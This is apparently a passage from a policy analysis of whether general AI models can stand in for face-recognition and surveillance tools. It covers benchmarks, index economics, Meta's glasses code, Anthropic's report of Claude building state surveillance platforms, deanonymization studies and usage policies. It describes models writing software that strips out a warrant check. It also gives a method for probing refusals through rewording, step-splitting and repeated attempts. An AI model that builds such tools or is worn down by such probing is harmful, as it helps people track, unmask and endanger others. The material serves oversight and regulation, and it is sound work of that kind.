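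Larger models were not reliably better. InternVL3 averaged 72.6% with 38 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 72.1% with 8 billion, and the largest Qwen2.5-VL model did worse than the middle one. Extra training on face tasks helped a little. FaceLLM-8B, a version of InternVL3 with such training, averaged 74.0%.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel also tested the better models on Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), a set with equal numbers of pairs from four ethnic groups. The best general model, Valley2, scored 69.5%, and the specialist trained on real photos scored 98.4%. The specialist's score may be too high because its training photos and RFW's pictures both come from MS-Celeb, a large collection of celebrity photos, and may include some of the same people. The specialist trained on computer-generated faces doesn't have this overlap, and it scored 83.4%, still 14 points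 ahead of Valley2.

### The study of March 2026

A yes-or-no answer fixes the threshold in advance, so it can't show how a model would do at a stricter setting. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) avoided this by asking models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that two photos showed the same person, then applying different thresholds to the ratings. It tested nine open-weight models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters, but dropped one because it only ever gave two different scores.

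| Model | Equal error rate, IJB-C | Equal error rate, RFW | Same-person pairs recognised on IJB-C at a 0.1% false match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B (extra training on faces) | 5.1% | 29.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.5% | 34.4% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.4% | 35.0% | 26.4% |
| Idefics3-8B | 11.2% | 35.1% | setting out of reach |
| Valley2 | 16.2% | 39.7% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.9% | 43.1% | setting out of reach |
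| Ovis1.5-Llama3-8B | 30.9% | 49.2% | setting out of reach |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 33.7% | 50.4% | 1.6% |

Three models could not reach the strict setting because they gave too few distinct scores for a threshold to separate the pairs finely enough.

The same models performed very differently on the two photo sets, which Öztürk and colleagues attribute to the number of images per person. IJB-C, a collection of photos and video frames, has about 20 images on each side of a comparison, while RFW has about four. The researchers had the model score every image on one side against every image on the other and averaged the scores, which smooths out many bad guesses. Someone with a single snapshot of a stranger is much closer to the RFW test, where the best general model was wrong about a third of the time.

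The RFW results also agree with the earlier benchmark. Qwen2-VL-7B answered 67.8% of RFW pairs correctly in October 2025, an error rate of about 32%, and its equal error rate in March 2026 was 34.4%. Two different prompts gave almost the same result, so poor wording is less likely to explain the weakness.

Error rates differed between racial groups. On RFW, all eight models had their highest equal error rates on African faces. FaceLLM-8B, the most accurate, had an equal error rate of 35.3% for African faces and 21.2% for Asian ones. On IJB-C, however, white faces had the highest rate for five of the eight models. A user who acts on such a model's answer is therefore more likely to accuse the wrong person in some groups than in others, and the groups most at risk depend on the model and the photos.

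Neither study included a closed model such as GPT or Gemini. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel explain that the licences of the photo sets ruled out commercial models. They cite 2024 research that tried ChatGPT on face verification, but models have improved enormously since then. The published figures describe small open models of about 2024 and 2025, so a regulator should not treat them as a ceiling on what the best models of late 2026 can do. In the geolocation tests, small open-weight models trailed the large closed ones by more than 20 points, and the same could be true of faces. Developers' rules against naming people make this harder to find out, because a model that refuses to name someone may still be able to.

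### What a large index does to a small error rate

A face search compares one face with every face in the index. If the index holds N faces and the false match rate is f, the search produces about N × f false matches.

| Faces in the index | False matches at a rate of 0.1% | False matches at a rate of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (a company's staff page) | about 0.5 | almost none |
| 1 million (a large city) | about 1,000 | about 1 |
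| 70 billion (the number of images Clearview claims) | about 70 million | about 70,000 |

An average of one false match is still a problem. If the person in the photo is not in the index, a search of a million faces at a false match rate of one in a million has about a 63% chance of returning at least one stranger. An operator who expects one match and gets one could easily believe it is correct.

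At a 0.1% false match rate, the best general model in the March 2026 study recognised 26% of same-person pairs. By the same calculation, a search of a million people would return about 1,000 strangers and have roughly a one in four chance of including the right person. At a looser threshold, with a 1% false match rate, Qwen2-VL-7B recognised 60% of same-person pairs, but the search would return 10,000 strangers. These figures are for about 20 images per person. On RFW, at the same 1% rate, the model recognised about one pair in 200.

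A search tool can show only the top 20 or so results, which helps when the right face scores well above everyone else's, but not much when a thousand strangers score about as high. The simple sum also treats every stranger as equally likely to cause a false match, but an index of real people includes siblings and lookalikes. False match rates also differ between groups. With the threshold set for a 1% rate overall, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate for one ethnic group was 3.7 times its rate for another.

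The low false match rates needed for a large search are hard to measure. To estimate a rate of one in a million, a tester needs at least several million pairs of different people. Öztürk and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons, and if about half showed different people, a 0.1% rate corresponds to only five false matches. Tests of this size can rule out a general model for searching a city, but they cannot establish that it is accurate enough.

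Cost is the other obstacle. Suppose a developer charges a tenth of a cent per comparison. Comparing one photo with a million stored faces would cost $1,000, and each new photo would cost another $1,000, because the model has to process both pictures again for every comparison. Comparing one photo with 70 billion images would cost $70 million.

Specialist software avoids this by doing the slow step, converting each stored photo to an embedding, in advance. A new search then needs only one new embedding and a million similarity scores. If each embedding is a list of 2,048 numbers, the scores take about two billion multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in roughly a second. At about 8 kilobytes each, a million embeddings take up about 8 gigabytes.

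Someone who runs an open-weight model privately doesn't pay the developer but still has to supply the computing. Öztürk and colleagues needed about 20 days on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, to run each model on the 10,000 comparisons. That is nearly three minutes per comparison, mostly because each one covered many pairs of images. At that speed, one search of a million people would take the chip five and a half years. Comparing single photos would be far quicker but also far less accurate.

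A user could save money by having specialist software pick the 50 most similar faces and asking a general model to judge only those. The specialist software would then do the search, and the general model would replace the trained person who reviews the results.

### Why the index is the scarce part

Buchodi tested this in the Meta app, where the face recognition feature, called NameTag in the code, was switched off for ordinary users. Buchodi triggered it directly with a 1970 portrait of the philosopher Michel Foucault. With an empty index, the software found the face and computed its 2,048-number embedding but produced no name. Buchodi then added a single embedding to the index and ran the same algorithm again, and the phone identified Michel Foucault.

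Meta invented very little of that algorithm. The models that detect and convert faces follow designs that researchers have published with working code, although Meta's converter seems to be larger than the public version. The index runs on sqlite-vec, a free add-on for a common database program. A developer can train a decent matcher without a private collection of real faces, since the network trained on computer-generated faces beat every general model on all six sets in the October 2025 benchmark.

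The labelled photos are harder to get, and they limit how often a search can succeed. The chance of success is the chance that the index includes the person multiplied by the true match rate. If an index covers 60% of the people a user might look for, and the software recognises 95% of those it covers, a search succeeds 57% of the time. Improving the match rate to 99.9% raises that only to about 60%, while widening the coverage to 90% instead raises it to about 86%.

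Coverage is expensive because the photos are scattered across millions of websites and have to be collected again as people post new ones. It also carries legal risk. Clearview's 2022 settlement resolved a lawsuit over collecting faceprints without consent. Training a language model doesn't build anything equivalent. The developer may well have used some of the same web pages, but the model has no searchable list of faces and can't add a person the day after their photo appears.

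Anyone can make a small index. A person who photographs a stranger leaving an office can save the 500 portraits from the company's staff page and compare the photo with each one. There would be few false matches, and using a general model would cost 50 cents, at a tenth of a cent per comparison. The small open models in the March 2026 study would probably fail, because they did badly with few images and a staff page offers only one portrait per person. Free face-matching software would probably succeed, and neither Clearview's vetting nor a model developer's safeguards would stop this person from using it.

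### Getting a name without an index

A general model may be able to name famous people from its training. This poses little threat to private people, but it complicates testing. One set in the October 2025 benchmark contains only celebrities. A general model that recognises both pictures as the same actor can answer correctly without being good at comparing strangers, so its score may overstate how well it would do on a stalker's target. A fair test would use consenting people who have almost no public photos.

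The rest of a photo can also identify the person. It may show a name badge, or a sports shirt with a club crest and a number that a model with web search can look up in the team list. This uses the same skill that makes general models good at geolocation, and it doesn't require a face. The face benchmarks can't measure it because they use pictures cropped to the face, so a regulator who relies on them would miss the kind of identification that general models are probably best at. A more realistic test would use whole photos with their captions and count how often the model names the person correctly by any method.

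A user can also combine a general-purpose model with someone else's index of faces. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, built a system that took a face seen through Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses and returned the person's name, home address and phone number. *I-XRAY* describes how the system worked, without naming every product they used. A face search engine found web pages with pictures of the same person, and a language model inferred the name from details across those pages. A search of FastPeopleSearch, a website that sells or gives away personal records, then supplied the address, phone number and relatives.

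The language model did the reading that an investigator would otherwise have done, without having to recognise any faces. The students credit it with making the whole process automatic. This was the new part in 2024, since face search engines and people-search sites were already open to the public.

The students tried the glasses on people around campus. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* reported that the demonstration video showed some tests on unsuspecting people, and that the students were not releasing their code. The students gave no success rate, so their account shows that the method can work but not how often. At least one person was easy to identify, according to LISNews' *Meta smart glasses can be used to dox anyone in seconds*, while an attempt on the 404 Media reporter Joseph Cox failed because he had opted out of PimEyes.

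Cox's case is a real-world example of the empty index. The glasses, the language model and the address records were all still available, but removing Cox's photos from one collection was enough to prevent a match. Nguyen and Ardayfio therefore published instructions for opting out of PimEyes, a similar engine called Facecheck.id and the main people-search sites. Opting out protects only people who have heard of these companies, and some users told the students that removal from FastPeopleSearch was unreliable. Some indexes may also have owners who don't let people opt out.

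### Platforms that already have the photos

Social media companies can get labelled faces without scraping the web, because their users have spent two decades uploading photos and tagging the people in them. Facebook used face recognition to suggest whom to tag until 2021, when Meta retired the feature over privacy concerns. Meta brought the technology back in 2024 to detect scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces.

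NameTag would have added face recognition to Meta's smart glasses. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the code had been in the Meta AI app since January 2026 and had reached 50 million phones by the time WIRED reported it in early June. Engadget's *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature* (2026) describes a feature that would capture the faces of people the wearer met and alert the wearer when they appeared again. Meta said that it was only exploring such features, that nothing had shipped to consumers and that it was "not building a central face database".

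Buchodi's findings support part of this. The feature did not appear on an ordinary account, and Buchodi never saw Meta send identity data to the phone. But the index sat in a part of the app that Meta designed to synchronise data from elsewhere, so the company could have filled it remotely. When the software did not recognise a face, it saved the cropped picture and its embedding on the phone, unencrypted, in a folder called NameTagsPending, a name that suggests the faces were waiting for a label.

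Meta's promise about a central database leaves room for different designs. Meta could, for example, send each phone only the faces and names of the wearer's Facebook friends. An index of a few hundred people would cause almost no false matches, and Meta would not need a central database of the kind people imagine. The feature would then recognise acquaintances rather than strangers. How many strangers it could name would depend on how many faces Meta sent, which the company could change with an update.

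Meta removed the code almost as soon as it became public. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's researchers had confirmed that the code was there, and EFF reported that an update on 5 June took out the models, the alerts and the databases. Meta denied that the timing was connected to WIRED's report and would not tell WIRED whether the feature might return. In August, *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) reported a new Meta patent on a system that would recognise people at an event and make a highlight reel of the evening. Companies patent many things they never sell, so the patent is weak evidence that Meta plans to release such a system, but the company is plainly still interested.

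A platform may not need to compare faces to name someone. In September 2026 Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah, posted an Instagram video of herself and one of her daughters singing in the car. Robins told Futurism that she had not said the girl's name in it, and that none of her existing posts on the account gave her children's names. *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Dupré, 2026) reports that when the video appeared on Facebook, Meta's AI assistant suggested asking who the child passenger was. Robins tapped the suggestion and got the names of both her daughters, including the one who wasn't in the video. Another suggested question gave their ages, which the assistant worked out from birthday posts and birth announcements.

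The evidence is one mother's account and her screenshots, and none of it shows that the assistant matched a face. The assistant seems to have combined Robins's page with years of posts by her relatives, including a grandmother's picture of one of the girls as a newborn. Robins had been careful about her daughters' names on her own account, but the grandparents had already published them. This appears to be identification from context, by a general-purpose assistant with access to an unusually rich collection of family posts. A stranger using ChatGPT would have had to find those posts first, and might not have been able to see them.

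## When the model builds or runs the tool

A face search company can lose a customer to a general-purpose model that is poor at matching faces. The customer was paying for software that someone had to write, and often for people to run it and read the results, and current models can do much of both jobs. Geolocation and face benchmarks don't measure this because they score only the answers a model gives on its own.

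The fullest record of general-purpose models building or running specialist tools is Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which covers operations the company found and shut down on its own service between December 2025 and August 2026. Several were surveillance projects run by governments or their suppliers.

### Doing the vendor's engineering

Lakana 360, the Bamako consultant's platform for Mali's state intelligence service, collects call records, text messages and voice calls from about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic found that the platform could also recognise a voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption or a VPN, and infer secret meetings. An officer could enter any phone number and get a written intelligence dossier on it.

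Claude designed and wrote the software, but a different language model running on the agency's own machines produced the dossiers, so the platform kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account.

Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records. The consultant designed the platform to get around that rule and had Claude remove the warrant check from the part that writes dossiers. A commercial vendor might have resisted this, since its reputation or export licence could depend on such checks. Some vendors would have agreed, but a vendor is at least one more party that can refuse. Here the only outsider who could object was Anthropic, which acted when the platform was already running.

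The Malian state already had the data and lacked only the engineers. A stalker with the same subscription could have the model write similar software but would have no call records to put into it. A general model is therefore a much closer substitute for a surveillance vendor when the customer is a government than when it is a private person.

But private data can be collected, and two Iranian units used Claude to collect it. Anthropic banned 16 of their accounts and concluded with high confidence that both units were associated with Iran's paramilitary domestic security bodies. One, a provincial unit in Qom, relied on Claude for its engineering work. It built a Firefox browser extension that looked like a tool for checking prayer times and harvested the identities of users from major social networks. It also built software that linked phone numbers to names, a tool for unmasking users of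 a messaging service, and a fake web page that collected national ID details.

The other unit belonged to an organisation with seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces. The organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. The unit used Claude to build a web interface for Arman, a case-management system that both units fed information into. A person's file in Arman holds their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab for "action". The unit also analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

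The Firefox extension is directly relevant to face search, where the scarce part is the index of labelled photos. The extension was built to index social media identities, and a model wrote much of its code. Someone who wanted to collect named faces would need similar software. They would still have to run it against millions of pages and keep it working as websites changed their defences, so a model's help with the code reduces the work of building an index but leaves much of it.

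### Doing the analyst's reading

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company that sells surveillance products. The account's user, who was working for S2T or on its behalf, gave Claude social media posts in batches of about 25 and got back each author's likely location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating for each. The platform sorted people in Iran and the Persian Gulf into six groups, such as clerical, military and diaspora, and produced briefings in formal Arabic that read like government reports. The user also prepared more than 255 fake social media accounts.

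Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that S2T later used it against real targets. Its description matches an S2T brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories found in leaked Colombian military files in 2023. So the specialist vendor was a customer of the general model, presumably because a model sorts posts more cheaply than staff do. This complicates any comparison between the two kinds of tool, since the specialist product may be a general model sold with a government-style interface.

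An operation against religious groups went further in replacing people. Anthropic believes a group of accounts it banned belonged to an intelligence desk aligned with the Chinese government, where one operator ran four streams of work at once. Claude read sources in several languages and filled in templates with each target's China-related activities, scandals and any leverage officials could use against them. The targets included senior Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist groups and followers of Falun Gong. Some were private citizens. The desk gathered birth dates, immigration dates, social media handles and floor plans of religious buildings.

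Anthropic says the unit once had many teams of analysts and shrank to a single office that produced thousands of investigations a month. The company gives no staffing figures and does not explain how it knows the unit's earlier size. The number of investigations also does not measure their quality.

In another Chinese case, an operator who knew no Arabic used Claude over several days to try to recruit informants in Syria who could report on Uyghur soldiers there. The model wrote messages in the local dialect and translated the replies. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. Without the model, the operator would have needed at least one fluent Arabic speaker who could be trusted with the work.

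Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing who governments target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The cases mostly support this, since the targets were dissidents and minorities that these governments have pursued for decades. Cheaper surveillance could still reach less prominent people, because an office that produces thousands of files a month has time to investigate parish volunteers, when a few analysts would have to concentrate on cardinals.

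### Testing the analyst's work

Cases like these show that people use models for an analyst's work. In the same series as its photo tests, Anthropic measured how well models do one part of that work, linking accounts that belong to the same person. It had a model write simulated posts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook for two fictional protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata. The resulting 200 tasks had three levels of difficulty, which depended partly on the number of accounts and how little evidence connected them. The score penalised both missed links and false ones.

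Mythos Preview did best. Kimi K3, the open-weight model, did about as well as the leading models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, where the fictional people were more careful. In a second exercise, which involved sorting people by relevance to an investigation, Kimi K3 matched Mythos 5 and Opus 5. Anthropic admits that the simulated posts were repetitive and unnatural, so the models' ranking is more informative than their scores.

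The other test used real posts from GeoText, a collection of public tweets from 2010 with the sender's coordinates attached. Anthropic hid the coordinates, gave six models a restricted search tool, and asked them to work out where each of 1,697 people lived from a week of their posts. It defined each person's home as the centre of the small area they tweeted from most often.

| Model | Median distance from home |
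|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 20.1 km |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 20.9 km |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21.7 km |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 26.4 km |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 31.0 km |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.3 km |
| Always guessing New York City | 727 km |

The models differed much less in accuracy than they did on photos, where Kimi K3's median error was ten times Mythos Preview's. Restricting a developer's best model would therefore do little to stop this kind of search, because a free model comes within a few kilometres of the same result.

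An error of 20 km usually means the model found the right metropolitan area but nothing more precise. For 135 people, or 8%, at least one of the six models reliably guessed a location within 1 km of home. Anthropic found that 95 of them had mentioned something like a hall of residence, a named venue or a street. For another 17, the models worked from dialect, local television, transit lines or sports teams. Anthropic attributed the remaining 23 mostly to luck, because the person happened to live near the middle of the city that the model named. Excluding those 23, ordinary posts gave away the neighbourhood of about 7% of people within a week.

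GeoText has been public for as long as its tweets have, so the models might have remembered it. To check, Anthropic asked them the same question about 185 users but gave them only the pseudonyms. No model did better than always guessing New York. The test may understate the danger, because a week of posts is much less than most accounts contain and Anthropic blocked searches that quoted the posts. Even so, the models regularly tried to identify the users. One user's memorial to a grandmother included her surname, and two models searched genealogy records for it. They found the family's metropolitan area but placed the user about 90 km from home.

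Research from outside the company found something similar using real accounts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) studied people who post on Hacker News, a technology forum. Most of the six researchers are at ETH Zurich, but one works at Anthropic. The team found 338 users whose forum profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, summarised each person's posts, removed names, handles and links, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to answer in most of the remaining cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

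People who link their forum account to LinkedIn are not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues warn that they are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous users. The agents identified between 25% and 52% of the users in two smaller Reddit sets. The agent also seems to have identified nine of 33 scientists who had given partly redacted interviews about their work, though the researchers had to judge those matches by hand. The researchers expect error rates to carry over to real targets better than success rates. In the main test, one name in ten was wrong, which would be a serious problem for a police force but a small one for a harasser.

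The researchers also built a search in stages to see what the language model contributed. A model extracts personal details from the posts, and software converts them into embeddings and finds the most similar profiles in a large collection. A model then reads this shortlist and decides whether any profile matches. When the tool was set so that 99% of its matches were right, the embedding search alone found 4.4% of the people, and adding the reading step raised this to 45.1%. An older method built for structured data found 0.1%. Face search could combine software and a general model in the same way, with the model also weighing the captions and dates around each photo.

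Lermen and colleagues argue that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, but at a lower price. At their rates, investigating a thousand accounts would cost at most $4,000, and the user wouldn't need to hire an investigator or get a vendor's approval.

### Protein design, where laboratories measured the result

Unlike the surveillance cases, protein design allows a physical test of whether the work succeeded. Researchers often want a binder, a small protein that attaches to a chosen target protein, as a first step towards a drug. Until recently, researchers used specialist models to design binders, such as RFdiffusion, which designs a protein's shape, and SolubleMPNN, which chooses a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape.

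OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) presented evidence that the company's general models can design proteins themselves. 羅 (2026) describes the main experiment in *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號* ("GPT designs proteins, 35 show binding signals"). OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins with the intended binding site marked, and the model wrote code that designed binder shapes. SolubleMPNN then supplied the sequences, and other specialist models helped choose which candidates to make. An outside company, Onava, made and tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) showed signs of binding. The 35 included at least one for each target, but 18 were for the same target.

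凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) ("OpenAI says GPT-6 can design protein structures on its own, but its success rate still trails specialist models") compares this with the 19% in RFdiffusion's original paper. The two figures come from separate experiments, so they don't show which tool is better. In a computer-only benchmark, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 did not replace the whole set of specialist tools, because it still needed one specialist model to write the sequences and others to filter them.

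That matters less if the general model can run the specialist tools itself. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, August 2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview a list of 16 targets and a cloud computing account with no design software installed. The models researched the targets, downloaded and set up open-source design tools, chose which part of each target to aim for and returned 30 ranked designs per target, with no human input on any design decision. Two outside laboratories tested the designs without knowing which model had produced each one. Of the 1,320 designs with usable results, 354 (27%) bound, and the models found binders for 14 of 15 targets.

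The hit rate was more than twice that of OpenAI's experiment, though again the targets were mostly different, and so were the tests. The comparison is more direct for a protein called RBX1, where 28 of Claude's 90 binder designs worked, compared with 9 of 245 entries in an earlier open competition to design binders for it.

Human experts contributed at the start through the models' instructions, which were about 16,000 words long. Roughly a third of that was scientific guidance on how to run such a project. Anthropic has published the instructions, so experts don't have to write that guidance again. Shanehsazzadeh concludes that any laboratory could now run such a campaign. This slightly overstates how accessible it is, since the computing budget was $10,000 for a single target, not including the cost of making the proteins.

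The experiment also left out the trained weights of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, because of their licence, and used open models to judge which designs were likely to bind. On an existing set of 3,532 tested designs, a combination of three open models separated binders from failures better than AlphaFold 3, with an average precision of 0.66 against 0.55. The margin is uncertain, but the licence does not seem to have hindered the project much. Restricting one tool has little effect when an agent can assemble a substitute from freely available parts.

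A model may not need a finished tool to download. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, with OpenAI's filters for biological content switched off. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and at running protein-design workflows. A vendor that publishes its method but withholds the software is relying on the software being hard to rebuild, and models have made rebuilding it easier. Secret training data, such as Graylark's street images, protects a vendor better.

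### How far the case reports can be trusted

Anthropic's threat report cannot show how common any of this is. The company chose cases that were notable and new, and it describes them as untypical of misuse. It could find only Claude users whom it managed to detect, so the report would miss anyone who had an open-weight model write the same software on a private computer. The company doesn't give the number of accounts it examined, so nobody can work out a rate, and a rise in published cases between reports could come from better detection.

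It is even harder to know what these people would have managed without the model. Anthropic tries to judge how much Claude added in speed, scale and depth, but it has no comparison group. Most of the actors already had a working operation. S2T was advertising a similar product by 2023, the Iranian units were adding to an existing system, and the Chinese desk had previously employed teams of people. In those cases Claude probably saved money and time. Mali is the case most likely to involve a new capability, but even there the agency might have bought a platform from a company like S2T or used a different model. A Malian journalist would have been under surveillance either way, but a purchase would have involved a vendor and perhaps required an export licence.

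Nearly all the evidence on surveillance comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people read it. The company sells access to a hosted model with safeguards and uses these findings to argue that such safeguards are necessary. Its tests rate Kimi K3 as dangerously capable, and in the threat report it accuses Kimi's maker, Moonshot AI, of covertly copying Claude. None of this makes the measurements wrong, and parts of the report are embarrassing for Anthropic, which admits that its own product helped build Lakana 360 and that the product's refusals were inconsistent.

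Outside evidence varies by case. Forbidden Stories had documented S2T's product independently. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have recorded abductions by Mali's security services, but that is evidence about the customer, not the software. Anthropic's account is the only evidence for the religious-affairs desk. The protein results are better supported, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both profit from them, because outside laboratories measured them and Anthropic released its designs and binding data for others to check. A comparable test for surveillance would give two groups of programmers the same specification and invented phone records, let only one group use a model, and compare how long each took to produce a working system.

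## Checking the general-purpose model's own restrictions

A general-purpose model can have an ability and still refuse to use it. When a test shows that a model matches a specialist tool, a regulator should therefore check what ordinary users can get from the model. This can differ a lot from the test results because testers sometimes work with safeguards switched off, as SecureBio did when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol's biology skills. Developers do much more to stop their models identifying a stranger from their face than to stop them working out where a stranger's photo was taken. Their safeguards have also worked poorly against people who ask for surveillance software instead of a direct answer.

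### Six things to check, in order

1. Read the written policy. It gives the company grounds for closing an account, but it stops nobody by itself.

2. Test the trained refusal. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and whether a model declines can depend on the wording. A tester should put each request in several ways, in more than one language and broken into small steps, and repeat it.

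3. Look for filters. A filter is separate software that checks a prompt or an answer and can block it, even if the model itself would have complied. Developers may use different filters in their chat apps and in the interface they sell to programmers, so both need testing.

4. Ask about monitoring and bans. Monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, so a handful of test prompts reveals little about it. The developer would have to disclose how many accounts it closes for this kind of misuse and how long each one had been active.

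5. Find out who can open an account, and whether the company ever checks a user's identity.

6. Try the best open-weight model on the same task, since none of the first five checks applies to someone who runs it privately.

The second check needs repeated attempts because users can also try more than once. If a model refuses 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With a 99% refusal rate, the chance is still about 10% after ten attempts and reaches 50% after about 70. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse one wording every time and accept another on the first try. But a refusal rate measured on single attempts will usually make a model look safer than it is, unless monitoring catches people who keep trying.

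### What the companies forbid

Companies have been more open about their rules than about how they enforce them. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reported that all ten leading developers it examined published their forbidden uses. Only three disclosed how they enforced the rules, and only two gave users any reason when enforcing them. Some companies now explain more. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page, describes automated detection backed by human review, notices to users, account restrictions for repeat offenders and an appeal. It gives no figures, so a regulator still can't tell how often any of this happens.

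The table below compares the rules in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, makes Grok. The last row covers Meta's (2026) rules for apps on its AI glasses.

| Developer | Faces and names | Tracking or locating people | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No face recognition databases without consent, and no "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces" | No monitoring or profiling with private information unless the person has authorised it | Case by case, for approved partners |
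| Anthropic | No facial recognition to target or track people without consent | No tracking without consent, and no unmasking or locating people in order to harm them | Journalism and apps that people have opted into, among others; tailored contracts for some governments |
| Google | No use of biometrics without "legally-required consent" | No tracking or monitoring without consent | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic uses, or a substantial public benefit |
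| SpaceXSI | No specific rule | No stalking or doxing (publishing someone's private details) | None for these uses |
| Meta, glasses apps | No identifying people by face or voice | No analysing bystanders to help a user make unwanted approaches | Accessibility apps and other specific uses, with prior approval |

None of these companies has a rule about working out where a photo was taken. The nearest rules depend on the user's purpose. Anthropic, for example, forbids locating people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". A stalker who uploads a picture of a balcony and asks for the street would break that rule, but someone trying to remember where they stayed in 2019 could make an identical request without breaking it.

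OpenAI's policy doesn't specifically forbid asking a model to name a person in a single photo. It bans two large-scale uses, face databases and real-time identification in public. Only the policy's broader privacy rule and the model's own refusals restrict a request about one face. Those refusals can change from one model to the next without a change in the policy, so a regulator has to test each new model.

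Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids using agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, with "facial recognition or biometric identification software or websites". This would rule out having Claude open a browser and upload a face to PimEyes, whatever the user's reason. Anthropic also forbids building or improving surveillance tools, so the software for Mali's intelligence service was against the rules, and the failure was in enforcing them.

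OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on police work are nearly the reverse of the specialist vendors' rules. Graylark and Clearview sell to police and refuse private individuals. OpenAI lets private individuals use its models within its policy but requires police to get approval first. Anthropic bans monitoring in law enforcement investigations, although it may relax its restrictions in a government contract. A detective who uploads a suspect's photo to an ordinary ChatGPT account is probably breaking OpenAI's rules, but a hobbyist who uploads the same photo probably isn't.

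Meta's rules for its consumer AI are harder to determine. *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms*, from Somantix Ledger, a small newsletter that tracks policy changes, reported that Meta had deleted six prohibitions from its global terms, including one on scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The following week's issue, *Vol26, Issue 12 Smaller Changes*, reported that Meta had brought six such prohibitions into its global acceptable use policy. Meta may have moved the clauses from one document to the other. A compliance officer would need to read the current regional terms before relying on either account.

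### OpenAI's statement about o3

In April 2025, when people began using o3 to work out where photos were taken, OpenAI gave TechCrunch a statement, which PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* reproduced. OpenAI said that visual reasoning made ChatGPT more helpful in accessibility, research and "identifying locations in emergency response". It also said it had trained the models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, added safeguards meant to stop them "identifying private individuals in images", and was monitoring for abuse of its privacy rules.

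OpenAI's specific promises all concern people and their information. It presented finding a location as a benefit and did not say that the models would refuse to do it. PetaPixel's staff uploaded eight photos, including rows of flats in Istanbul and a hillside neighbourhood in Medellín, and ChatGPT offered a location for every one, getting five right by PetaPixel's count. Eight photos are too few to measure a refusal rate, but they show that a home in the picture was not enough to make the model refuse.

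In July 2023, Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* reported that an advanced version of ChatGPT could recognise people's faces, but that OpenAI was not ready to release the feature to the public. The company was worried about places where the law requires consent for using biometric data.

### Why faces and places get different treatment

The law explains part of the difference. OpenAI's customer guidance on the EU's AI Act lists banned practices, including building face databases by scraping the internet or CCTV footage, live biometric identification by police in public (with exceptions), and several other uses of biometric data. A developer that lets its model name faces therefore has to consider legal risk in Europe and anywhere else with a consent law. Locating a photo from poppies and road signs uses no biometric data, so those rules don't apply.

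There are also principled reasons to refuse to name faces. A name leads to an address and an employer, as the Harvard students showed with their glasses, and the person in the picture has had no chance to object. People can't change their face after someone has misused it. A wrong name can be as harmful as a right one. Most users also lose little from the refusal, because a general model without an index could rarely name a private person correctly from their face alone.

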